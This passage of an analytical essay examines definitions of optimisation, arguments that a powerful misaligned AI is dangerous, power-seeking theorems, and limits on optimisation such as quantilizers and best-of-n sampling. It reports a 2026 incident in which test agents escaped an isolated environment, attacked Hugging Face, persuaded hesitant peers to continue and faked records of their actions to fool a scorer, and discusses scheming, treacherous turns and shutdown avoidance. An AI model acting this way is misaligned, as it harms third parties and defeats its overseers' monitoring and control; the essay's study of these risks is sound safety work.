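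The essay at first counted an empty board as an optimising system because a stray live cell on it soon dies. It later withdrew the example because stray cells also die in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify. The essay lists several ways to measure the size of a target, such as counting live cells or finding the length of its shortest description, but doesn't settle on one, so Flint's problem of size remains unsolved even in this exact setting.

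The essay's test for retargeting is whether small changes to a pattern can make it robust for each of several goals. One example is a gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Rotating the gun sends the gliders into a different quarter of the board. The rotation changes many cells but takes few words to describe, so whether it is a small change depends, again, on the measure. Another example is a pattern that works as a computer, which we can retarget by changing its input.

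This computer also shows why it may be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. If a small change to the input gives the pattern a new goal, then the same change, made by chance by its surroundings, will stop it from reaching the old one. The essay suggests that there may be a general trade-off but does not prove it. An agent that could detect and undo unwanted changes to its goal might avoid much of this trade-off.

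Very robust patterns are hard to build in this world, because most patterns fall apart when anything touches them. In a discussion of the essay, one reader reported that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

### Internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A route planner that compares roads by travel time qualifies, but the bottle cap does not, because it compares nothing. The optimiser in that case was the engineer who searched through possible designs for the cap.

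Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system was optimised for from what it optimises. Training adjusts an image classifier to make few mistakes, but the finished classifier does not generally search for anything. If training produces a network that does search, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective. They give TreeQN as an example of a network that searches by design. It predicts and compares the results of possible sequences of actions as part of its calculation.

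Hubinger and colleagues say that plants follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, while human brains also search for ways to achieve goals. This is why people can do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. A tree is therefore an optimising system by Flint's definition but not an optimiser by theirs.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that this criterion leaves out some powerful optimisers. He uses "selection" for the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and then try another, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path, and each turn affects which turns are possible later.

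*Control vs Selection* illustrates the difference with a device that can teleport someone to any point in space and back. A person with this device could find a target by trying one point after another, while the missile has to steer towards it.

A control process can be simple or sophisticated. A thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats, because plants achieve complicated goals in varied environments even though no part of them seems to represent the target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is going but calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. A chess program is a controller in the actual game, where it can't take moves back, but it chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. A controller's search can only be as good as its model of the world.

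| System | Flint's test | Internal search | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | Neither in any useful sense |
| Ball in a valley | Yes | No | Neither, as it has no sensors |
| Thermostat and room | Yes | No | Control |
| Tree | Yes | No | Control |
| Guided missile and target | Yes | Probably not | Control |
| Chess program and opponent | Yes | Yes | Control, with selection inside |

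Demski doesn't formally define selection or control, and some cases have features of both. Suppose a gambler chooses repeatedly among several slot machines with unknown odds. The machines stay the same, and the gambler can try any of them at any time, as in selection. But each bad choice costs real money, so Demski counts this as control. He also considers that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and that a chess program may call for both.

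### A network that steers without visible search

A neural network might guide a robot through mazes to a door. The robot reaches the door from many starting points and finds its way back when we push it off course, but nobody who examines the network can find a search in it. Under Flint's test, the network, robot and maze together are an optimising system. Under Demski's division, the network is a controller, perhaps a powerful one. Hubinger and colleagues would call the network an optimiser only if it searches, and those who examined it may have missed a search.

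The network may have learned to go straight from its input to a good action. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* calls this amortised optimisation, because most of the computation happens during training. Direct optimisation instead searches for the best option each time. A chess player can do either, recognising a good move at a glance or working it out. The essay treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with humans using a mixture of both.

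In the Game of Life, too, powerful steering might not require search. *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* asks whether someone who controls only a small part of the starting grid could bring about a chosen state across a much larger area. A commenter expected the rest of a random grid to settle into much the same kind of debris everywhere. If someone found a way to clear it, a single fixed strategy might work across the whole grid. Finding that strategy could take great intelligence, but the pattern that carried it out would not need to contain an optimiser.

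Search may also happen outside the network. A reader of Flint's essay imagined a large network trained only to predict data, and an interface that uses it to determine how to carry out tasks. Neither is an optimising system alone, but the two together could be, and someone who examined only the network's internal calculations would miss this.

The criteria lead to different expectations about how a network might go wrong. Demski thinks that a controller without internal search could be severely misaligned, but would not explicitly plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. He adds that nobody understands such controllers well enough to be confident about this. A network that searches may also cope better with situations unlike those in its training, because it can compare new plans instead of relying on learned responses.

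Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to red things, and we can find out which by putting it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. This test works whether or not the agent searches. In a footnote, they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. So a network may have a goal of its own even if nobody has found a search inside it.

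## Testing the argument that a powerful misaligned optimiser is dangerous

Steering towards a target doesn't by itself make a system dangerous, as a thermostat shows. To show that a powerful AI would be dangerous, we also need claims about its target and about what could stop it from reaching that target. The argument starts from Yudkowsky's claim, in essays from 2008, that a system able to bring about outcomes very high in its preference ordering can do great good or harm, regardless of how it works internally. He and Soares made the full argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

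In *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, critics summarise the book's thesis. AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The critics complain that the book does not lay out its premises cleanly. In terms of regions and orderings, the argument needs five:

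1. A powerful AI reliably brings the world into a small target region, from many starting states and despite disturbances.
2. The AI's ordering of outcomes differs from ours.
3. Few states in the target region contain what people value.
4. The AI can actually reach the target region.
5. People cannot stop or correct the AI before it gets there.

If all five premises hold, the world probably ends up without what people value, possibly including people themselves. If each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is about 33%.

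### The 2026 Hugging Face incident

The most detailed recent evidence on whether AI systems keep pursuing a target comes from a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own, had to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

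Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort on reasoning.

They also recovered from a disturbance, as Flint's test requires. Shortly before the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the server that earlier agents had used for messages, which erased everything they had written. Within a day of the tests resuming, new agents were exchanging messages again. These were new runs, so the recovery probably came from a tendency the models shared rather than from one agent persisting with a plan.

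The agents worked out how to calculate the hidden data within hours, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the data, so days of extra effort did not improve their scores. An observer who knew what the agents wanted could have predicted that they would keep trying, but not that they would succeed, whereas the airport visitor could predict both.

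Some agents read the messages and refused to take part. The behaviour also depended on the setting. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products, and later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests can fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. METR's investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse. They left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they expect it made errors they did not catch.

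Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though this is a personal impression and not a measurement. She expects that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thinks they might then bring later, more capable models into it. A reader replied that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment were useful means. This description is less alarming, but the argument for danger doesn't require any other motive. The bigger difference between the incident and the scenario in the argument is the target, since a passing score on a test is very far from a lasting state of the whole world.

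### Counting the goals an AI might have

Developers reward an AI's behaviour during training rather than writing down its ordering, and the ordering is whatever results. On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI might steer towards something its developers didn't intend because "there are many ways to perform well in training." Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and most of them would lead to something different afterwards.

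This does happen in small systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a game. When keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that such errors will occur but doubts that they will be severe enough to be dangerous. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned, but it isn't a threat. He expects training on a wide range of situations to make large errors rarer, and notes that many known examples come from very simple systems.

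Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) attacks the reasoning more directly. It mainly targets an argument about scheming, or behaving well in training to gain power later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had suggested that training may well produce a schemer, because many goals could motivate a schemer and few could motivate an honest system. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general.

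Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. If every rule that fits the 992 examples were equally likely, the network would get about one in 20,000 of the other sums right. Real networks do far better. Training can also produce bad rules, since researchers have deliberately trained image classifiers to be nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids these networks even though they lie close by. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer what training will produce from which rules are most numerous, and they put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

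Evan Hubinger, who led *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and others in the discussion defended a corrected count, which counts the settings of a network's parameters rather than the rules the network could follow. If the settings take up 20 bits, a simple rule that fixes 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 settings produce it, while a complicated rule that fixes 15 is produced by only 32. The simple rule is then about 1,000 times more likely, which fits the fact that networks generalise.

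The corrected count answers the objection that counting arguments predict total failure to learn, but it doesn't by itself show that the AI will have a bad goal. Defenders of the counting argument add that the simplest goal need not be ours. They also argue that an AI that knows it is in training can behave well whatever its goal, so good behaviour is weak evidence of a good goal. A critic pointed to a game-playing agent that had learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the fault. But that agent was far too simple to scheme, so the example doesn't show what would happen with a system that could.

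*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, compares the dispute to a puzzle about how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Choosing the line's two ends at random gives 1/3, choosing its midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle gives 1/4. "Random" has no definite meaning until we say how we choose, whether we are choosing a line or a goal.

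A reader objected that almost any way of choosing goals would rarely produce friendly ones unless we built in a lot of specific information about people. The essay's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common because natural selection favours them. This seems right, and it shifts the question to what training selects for. Counting possible goals gives a baseline distribution, which may be a poor guide to a process that does not draw goals at random.

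### Two baselines for a habitable world

Suppose the AI does have a different ordering. Few arrangements of matter are good for people, but whether this means that few states in the AI's target region are good for them depends on the baseline.

Let V be the set of states that contain what people value, and T the AI's target region. Suppose the AI brings the world into T but does not change the relative probabilities of the states inside it. The probability of a good outcome is then

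P(V and T) / P(T).

If the target has nothing to do with human values, V and T are independent, so P(V and T) = P(V) × P(T). The probability of a good outcome is then P(V), its baseline probability.

If all arrangements of matter are equally likely, P(V) is almost zero. Nearly every way of arranging the atoms at the Earth's surface contains no living people, just as nearly every way of arranging the atoms of a Corolla contains no car. P(V) may be high if the baseline is instead the world continuing without the AI. If people would have a 99% chance of being alive and well in ten years without the AI, an AI with an independent target would leave that chance at 99%.

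For example, an AI's goal might be for all ten coins in a locked drawer to show heads. The baseline probability is 1/1024, so success counts as ten bits of optimisation. If the AI opens the drawer, turns the coins over and stops, everyone is as well off as before.

The first baseline describes an AI that rearranges everything to reach a target that specifies only a few features of the result. The second describes one that reaches its target by changing a few things and leaving the rest alone. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson note in *Extinction Risks from AI* that the world is already highly optimised and far from its disordered default. Plants renew the oxygen in the air, farmers grow food, and engineers repair water pipes. These processes make a habitable world a probable future, even though it is an extremely improbable arrangement of atoms.

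The rarity of good arrangements therefore proves little on its own. The argument has to show that strong optimisation would stop or overpower the processes that keep the world habitable, so that V and T are no longer independent. The amount of optimisation matters because ten bits of pure selection can make a disaster at most 1,024 times more likely, while the limit for a hundred bits is too high to be useful.

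### Competition for resources

One reason to expect conflict is that almost any goal can use more matter and energy. The AI with the coins might not stop once they all show heads. It could build a guard for the drawer, then a second in case the first fails, each making success slightly more certain. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions an older example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine set to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

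Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares developed an early formal model of this, which Thorstad (2024) describes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent decides how many resources to use in each region to maximise the total value across all regions. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it loses nothing by stripping it of resources, and it prefers to do so when they are worth more elsewhere.

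Whether a misaligned optimiser takes a resource depends on how much it must use up to collect it. If a forest contains ten units of energy and collecting them uses twelve, an optimiser that seeks energy leaves the forest alone. It also depends on whether the optimiser is indifferent to the forest, since one that places even a moderate value on it may do better by getting its energy elsewhere.

### What happens to the variables a goal leaves out

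Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about an AI that increases a proxy for what people value. In their model, a state of the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of each, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A physical constraint limits which states can occur, and each attribute uses some of the available resources, so the AI can free resources by reducing the attributes that the proxy leaves out.

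Their example is a system that recommends content to users. People value it for advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and its utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100. The system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, a total utility of 16. Its designers tell it to increase only revenue and engagement, as a proxy for utility. If it shifts resources evenly, utility first rises to 20, when all four values are 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. An early rise in utility is therefore no evidence that the proxy is safe.

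The loss in that example is limited. The main theorem requires two conditions for unlimited loss. First, for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. Second, a neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, whatever optimisation method the AI uses.

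A case with two attributes shows the first condition at work. Let x be the amount of computing and y the amount of food, both measured from today's level, and let x + y be at most zero. If people's utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, each further loss of food hurts more than the last. An AI that cares only about computing has these effects:

| Computing (x) | Food (y) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2.5 |
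| 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

If utility were instead x + y, each extra unit of computing would make up for the lost food, and utility would stay at zero for ever. The good states would then form an unbounded strip. The second condition also matters, because if food could never fall below −1, utility could not fall below −2.5.

The proof starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy value. Slightly reducing a neglected attribute in that state frees resources that can raise the proxy further, so the states with the highest proxy values must lie outside the acceptable set.

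The model supports the argument for danger by giving a reason why good states become rarer as optimisation continues, which the count of arrangements could not do. But the model assumes that everything people value competes with the AI's goal, so more food never makes more computing possible. A real AI that relied on human engineers to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them fed, at least until it could replace them.

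Belrose and Pope also give an example of a neglected variable, though for another purpose. A hospital's planning system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that generating more plans would lead the system to choose one that fools the lawsuit predictor, such as a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but would not make it blackmail anyone. That may be a good reply to fears of scheming, but the patient would still not get the surgery.

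### Would almost any goal cause extinction?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kovarik and colleagues consider an extreme version, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, in which almost any goal, pursued far enough, ends in human extinction. They ask what it would take to find out whether this is true, without taking a position themselves.

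The argument has four steps. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in terms of physics. An AI with an imperfect goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources. Enough disruption kills people, because they depend on their bodies and their environment. A powerful enough AI can get around restrictions on its actions by acting through people, building copies of itself, tampering with the restrictions or doing something nobody foresaw.

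A mathematical model can help us assess this argument only if it includes the things the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues compare the task to assessing the claim that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still is no use, however accurate it is otherwise. For extinction from AI, they conclude that a model must:

- build concepts such as "human" and "harm" out of simpler parts, since a model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty
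- let the agent modify or dismantle almost anything
- include outcomes that represent human extinction
- give the agent at least one way round its restrictions, such as other agents it can influence or the ability to copy itself
- come from a serious attempt to represent reality.

To prove anything with the model, experts must also be able to find nearly optimal strategies in it and show that they are nearly optimal. This is often possible in simple games and toy problems, but not in the real world. Each of the other requirements makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them may be too hard to solve. In that case, current science could not establish whether the danger is real.

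By this standard, the model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can't test the whole argument, because well-being is simply one of its attributes and the AI has no restrictions to evade. It can still test whether leaving something out of a goal is always harmful. The example with utility x + y shows that it isn't, so the argument needs the extra conditions.

The hypothesis also concerns only what happens as optimisation increases without limit. It would be true even if a goal became deadly only after a million bits of optimisation that no machine will ever achieve. Applying it to a particular AI requires a quantitative version that relates the amount of optimisation to the harm, which Kovarik and colleagues do not offer.

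### Power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most goals an agent could have. They model environments as Markov decision processes, in which the agent's current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy chooses the actions that lead to the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

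Suppose an agent can end in one of three final states: it can shut down, or it can stay on and then settle in either A or B. If the three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, shutting down is best in two of the six possible orderings. If staying on gave access to 1,000 final states, each with a different reward, shutting down would be best in one of every 1,001 orderings.

The proof relies on symmetry. If a reward function makes shutting down best, swapping the rewards of "off" and A makes staying on best. Swapping "off" with B instead has the same effect, so at least twice as many reward functions favour staying on as favour shutting down.

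Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, it is

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [highest total reward from s − reward at s],

where the average is over reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward loses in value with each step of delay: a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The subtraction removes the reward for merely starting in s, and the first factor turns the total into a rate per step. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, because it gets whatever reward its one state has. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3.

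Turner and colleagues make no claim about when dangerous power-seeking might become plausible, and their theorems cover only optimal policies. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that real systems learn.

Thorstad argues that even so, the theorems do not support the argument for catastrophe. He separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument needs the third claim. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

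The distinction is sound, and the theorems don't establish the third claim. An agent that stays switched on to finish a calculation keeps its options open in Turner's sense without harming anyone, and the model contains no people whose options could shrink as the agent's grow. But the comparison with the bank robber assumes an agent whose ordering includes other people's welfare, while the argument for danger is about an AI whose ordering leaves it out. The comparison is therefore reassuring only to the extent that training produces an AI that values other people's welfare.

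Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat rewards as if somebody had shuffled them, when the people who design AI systems choose rewards for a reason. In the example with three states, a developer who wants an agent to shut down can give "off" the highest reward. Belrose and Pope find the same weakness in counting goals. A defender can answer that the theorems show how much a developer has to get right, since only one shuffled reward function in 1,001 would do. But that is a danger only if getting it right is hard, and the theorems don't address whether it is.

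Thorstad's most intuitive objection is that the AI in the argument is a wise fool, clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to see why it shouldn't. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

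The Hugging Face incident, which came after Thorstad's paper, suggests that this kind of test proves little about behaviour. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of one agent that called the attack arguably unauthorised, then continued for the sake of the goal. Another hesitated until a fellow agent told it to go ahead. Thorstad distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from being motivated to avoid it. These agents had the knowledge but not enough of the motivation, while the agents that refused to join had both. But cheating on a test is a much smaller wrong than disempowering humanity, so the incident weakens Thorstad's reply without establishing the claim he disputes.

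### Which states can the AI reach?

Physical limits on speed, energy and information apply to every optimiser, and they shrink the set of outcomes people need to worry about. An AI cannot reach a target outside the realisable set, however strongly it pursues it, although the attempt could still do damage, as with Armstrong's AI that wants to write a sonnet in the Andromeda galaxy.

Capability has the opposite effect, because a more capable AI can reach more states. Suppose a weak AI can reach 16 states from the present one, 15 of them habitable, while a stronger one can reach 1,024, of which 40 are habitable. If each AI is equally likely to prefer any state it can reach, the chance of a habitable outcome falls from 94% to 4%. Most of the states a weak AI can reach are close to the present world, but as an AI gains power, most of the states within its reach may be far from it.

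The figures are invented, and equal likelihood is again an assumption. Greater reach also gives an AI more harmless ways to achieve a goal. An AI that can collect energy in space has less need to take it from farmland. But it would leave the farmland alone only if its ordering ranks doing so at least as high as taking it, and an AI whose goal is to collect as much energy as possible would use both sources.

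It is also hard to know in advance what a system can reach. OpenAI had tested its agents' isolated environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws and got out. METR found that the agents did things together that none could have done alone, so an estimate based on a single agent would have been too low.

### Can people push back?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to let people replace the AI's proxy or switch the AI off at regular intervals. Eventual harm is then no longer guaranteed. In the worst case, though, the best plan is to switch the AI off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of something people value for a tiny gain in the proxy.

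People do better if the AI reduces neglected attributes only when this helps the proxy. They can then give it a proxy made up of the things that matter most to them at the time, and change the proxy as conditions change. This reliably makes them better off until the things they value most are about equally important to them. It works only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, and does not interfere with their ability to change the proxy.

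Thorstad thinks that some of the dangers in the formal models have simple technical fixes, and that an argument for catastrophe must show why such fixes would fail. The incident gives his view some support. On 19 July, eight days after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, a security alert led OpenAI staff to them, and the company began shutting down the test runs. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

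That does not show that monitoring would work against an AI trying to evade it. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small trials that were easy to spot, and the agents meant them to fool the scoring program. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden much more if they had been trying to deceive human investigators.

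## Limiting how much optimisation an AI applies

Monitoring can catch a harmful action after an AI has started it. Another proposal is to limit how strongly the AI selects among its possible actions, so that it rarely chooses a harmful one. The designers use a source of behaviour they trust, such as people doing the same job, as the baseline distribution. Because the AI's goal may be wrong, they allow it only a fixed number of bits of selection from that baseline.

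### The selection inequality

Suppose an AI ranks the baseline's actions by a proxy for what its designers want. It discards all but the best fraction 2⁻ᵏ and picks at random from what remains, in proportion to the baseline probabilities. It has then applied k bits of selection. If H is the set of harmful actions and T is the top fraction,

P(harm after selection) = P(H and T) / P(T) ≤ P(H) / 2⁻ᵏ = 2ᵏ × P(H).

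The middle step holds because the harmful actions in the top fraction cannot be more probable than all the harmful actions together. So k bits of optimisation raise the probability of any harm by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. The designers don't have to list the harms in advance or know where the proxy is wrong.

If the baseline probability of harm is one in a million, 10 bits of optimisation can raise it to at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. With 20 bits, the probability can be multiplied by up to 1,048,576, which puts the limit above 1, so the inequality no longer constrains the probability.

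These figures describe the worst case, in which every harmful action scores well enough to reach the top fraction. If harm is unrelated to the score, its probability stays at one in a million. The same reasoning applies to the size of a harm. If every action's harm is measured as zero or more, k bits of optimisation multiply the average harm by at most 2ᵏ.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented an algorithm of this kind at a workshop in 2016. Her quantilizer ranks the actions in a baseline by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that uses the top 10% has an expected cost at most ten times the baseline's, and one that uses the top 1% at most a hundred times. These factors of ten and a hundred are about 3.3 and 6.6 bits.

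Sometimes only part of an action's baseline probability fits into the top fraction q. Suppose the best action has a baseline probability of 0.05, the second best 0.10 and the worst 0.85, and q is 0.1. The quantilizer picks the best action with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Only half of the second action's probability fits into the top tenth, so the quantilizer also picks that action with probability 0.5, and it never picks the worst one. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the baseline. As q approaches zero, it picks the best action that the baseline ever takes.

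Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility. If we know only the average cost of the baseline, all of that cost might come from a single action, and we can't tell which. A safe method therefore can't multiply the probability of any action by more than 1/q. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility under that restriction because it raises the best action's probability as far as allowed, then the next best action's, until the probabilities add up to 1.

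An alternative is to score each action partly by the proxy and partly by how closely it resembles human behaviour, then take the action with the highest total. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the possible loss from this method has no limit when the range of actions is continuous. The method picks one action every time, and people have almost no chance of taking exactly that action, so we cannot use their record to estimate the loss it would cause.

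### Losses that the average conceals

Carey also shows when the quantilizer's guarantee fails. He divides an action's true value into the reward the designers wrote down and an implicit part they left out. The guarantee requires an upper limit on the implicit part. Suppose half the baseline's actions have a hidden loss of 1,000 and the other half a hidden gain of 1,000. The baseline's average is zero, but a quantilizer might select only from the losing half. In such cases only imitation has a guarantee.

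He tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. The first proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, and the second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third task was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. AIs trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true objectives.

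Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of human players. One that used the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three where the guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may partly explain the weaker results, since the top tenth of 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games. The results support limiting selection rather than maximising a bad proxy, but they don't show that a quantilizer is usually better than copying people.

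### Does softer optimisation enlarge the target?

Soft optimisation means choosing among good actions instead of always taking the best one. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) argues that soft optimisation makes more goals acceptable, because an imprecise goal does less damage when the AI pursues it less strongly. He proposes measuring how reliable the AI's goal is and using the result to limit how much the AI optimises.

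We can test the claim with the selection inequality. Suppose a proxy and the true value both run from 0 to 1 and differ by an average of e over the baseline's actions. After k bits of selection, the average error is at most 2ᵏ × e. If the designers can tolerate an average error of 0.1, the inequality guarantees that three bits are safe when e is at most 0.0125, and that ten bits are safe when e is at most about 0.0001. Each bit of selection the designers give up doubles the e they can accept, so the guarantee does cover more goals.

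Softer optimisation can still make a particular goal more dangerous. Suppose an AI has sixteen equally likely actions, and its proxy ranks a good one first and a disastrous one second. A maximiser always takes the good action, but a quantilizer with three bits picks at random from the top two, so it takes the disastrous one half the time. Gillen's claim is therefore correct about guarantees but not about every goal. At zero bits, every goal is acceptable because the goal has no effect, so a larger target is useful only if enough optimisation remains to do the task.

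Gillen suggests measuring the error by checking the goal against examples held back from training. Theory also provides upper limits on a network's error, but they can be loose. He cites a limit of about 16% for a classifier of handwritten digits whose estimated true error was 1.8%. Under the simple rule above, overestimating the error ninefold reduces the permitted optimisation by about three bits. He acknowledges that neither method provides much information about situations that never occur in the training data.

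A follow-up project, described in *AISC team report: Soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), found that an AI with accurate beliefs about its proxy's errors should simply maximise expected value. In one example, the size of the error varies randomly from action to action. A very high score is then more likely to reflect a large error than a very good action, so actions with moderate scores are better choices. An AI that knew this would avoid extreme scores without any limit on its optimisation. But nobody can give an AI accurate beliefs about actions far outside the available data, and the report found that wrong beliefs bring the problem back. Gillen's limit requires knowing only the average error over ordinary behaviour, which is much easier to measure.

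### Picking the best of n answers

Developers of language models use a similar method called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The scoring model, called a reward model, predicts which answers people would prefer, so its score is a proxy for quality.

We can calculate how far this moves the model's output from its baseline. Give each answer a position u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the model's possible answers that score no higher. A single answer is equally likely to have any position. All n answers have positions below u with probability uⁿ, so picking the best makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline is the average logarithm of this factor,

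ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u for the best of n answers is −1/n. (This is the swapped version of the divergence in Garrabrant's measure.) Natural logarithms give the result in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits. For n = 64 it is 3.17 nats, or 4.6 bits.

Choosing the best of 64 answers gives a divergence of less than log₂ 64 = 6 bits, because only answers at the very top get the largest increase in probability, becoming 64 times as likely as before. The chosen answer falls outside the model's top 1/64 about 36% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/64 always chooses from the top 1/64 and makes every answer there exactly 64 times as likely, so its divergence is the full six bits.

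To limit harm, we should use six bits rather than 4.6. The chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the 64 is, so it is at most 64 (2^6) times as likely to be harmful as a baseline answer. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a family of measures that connects the two figures by giving increasing weight to the largest increases in probability. For n = 64, the measures range from 4.6 bits through 5.0 to a limit of 6.

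Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula for the divergence, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model can give just two answers, with equal probability, picking the better one never moves it more than one bit from its baseline, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. For n = 64, it overstates the divergence by at most 0.008 nats if no answer has a probability above one in a million.

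### How true quality falls as the proxy rises

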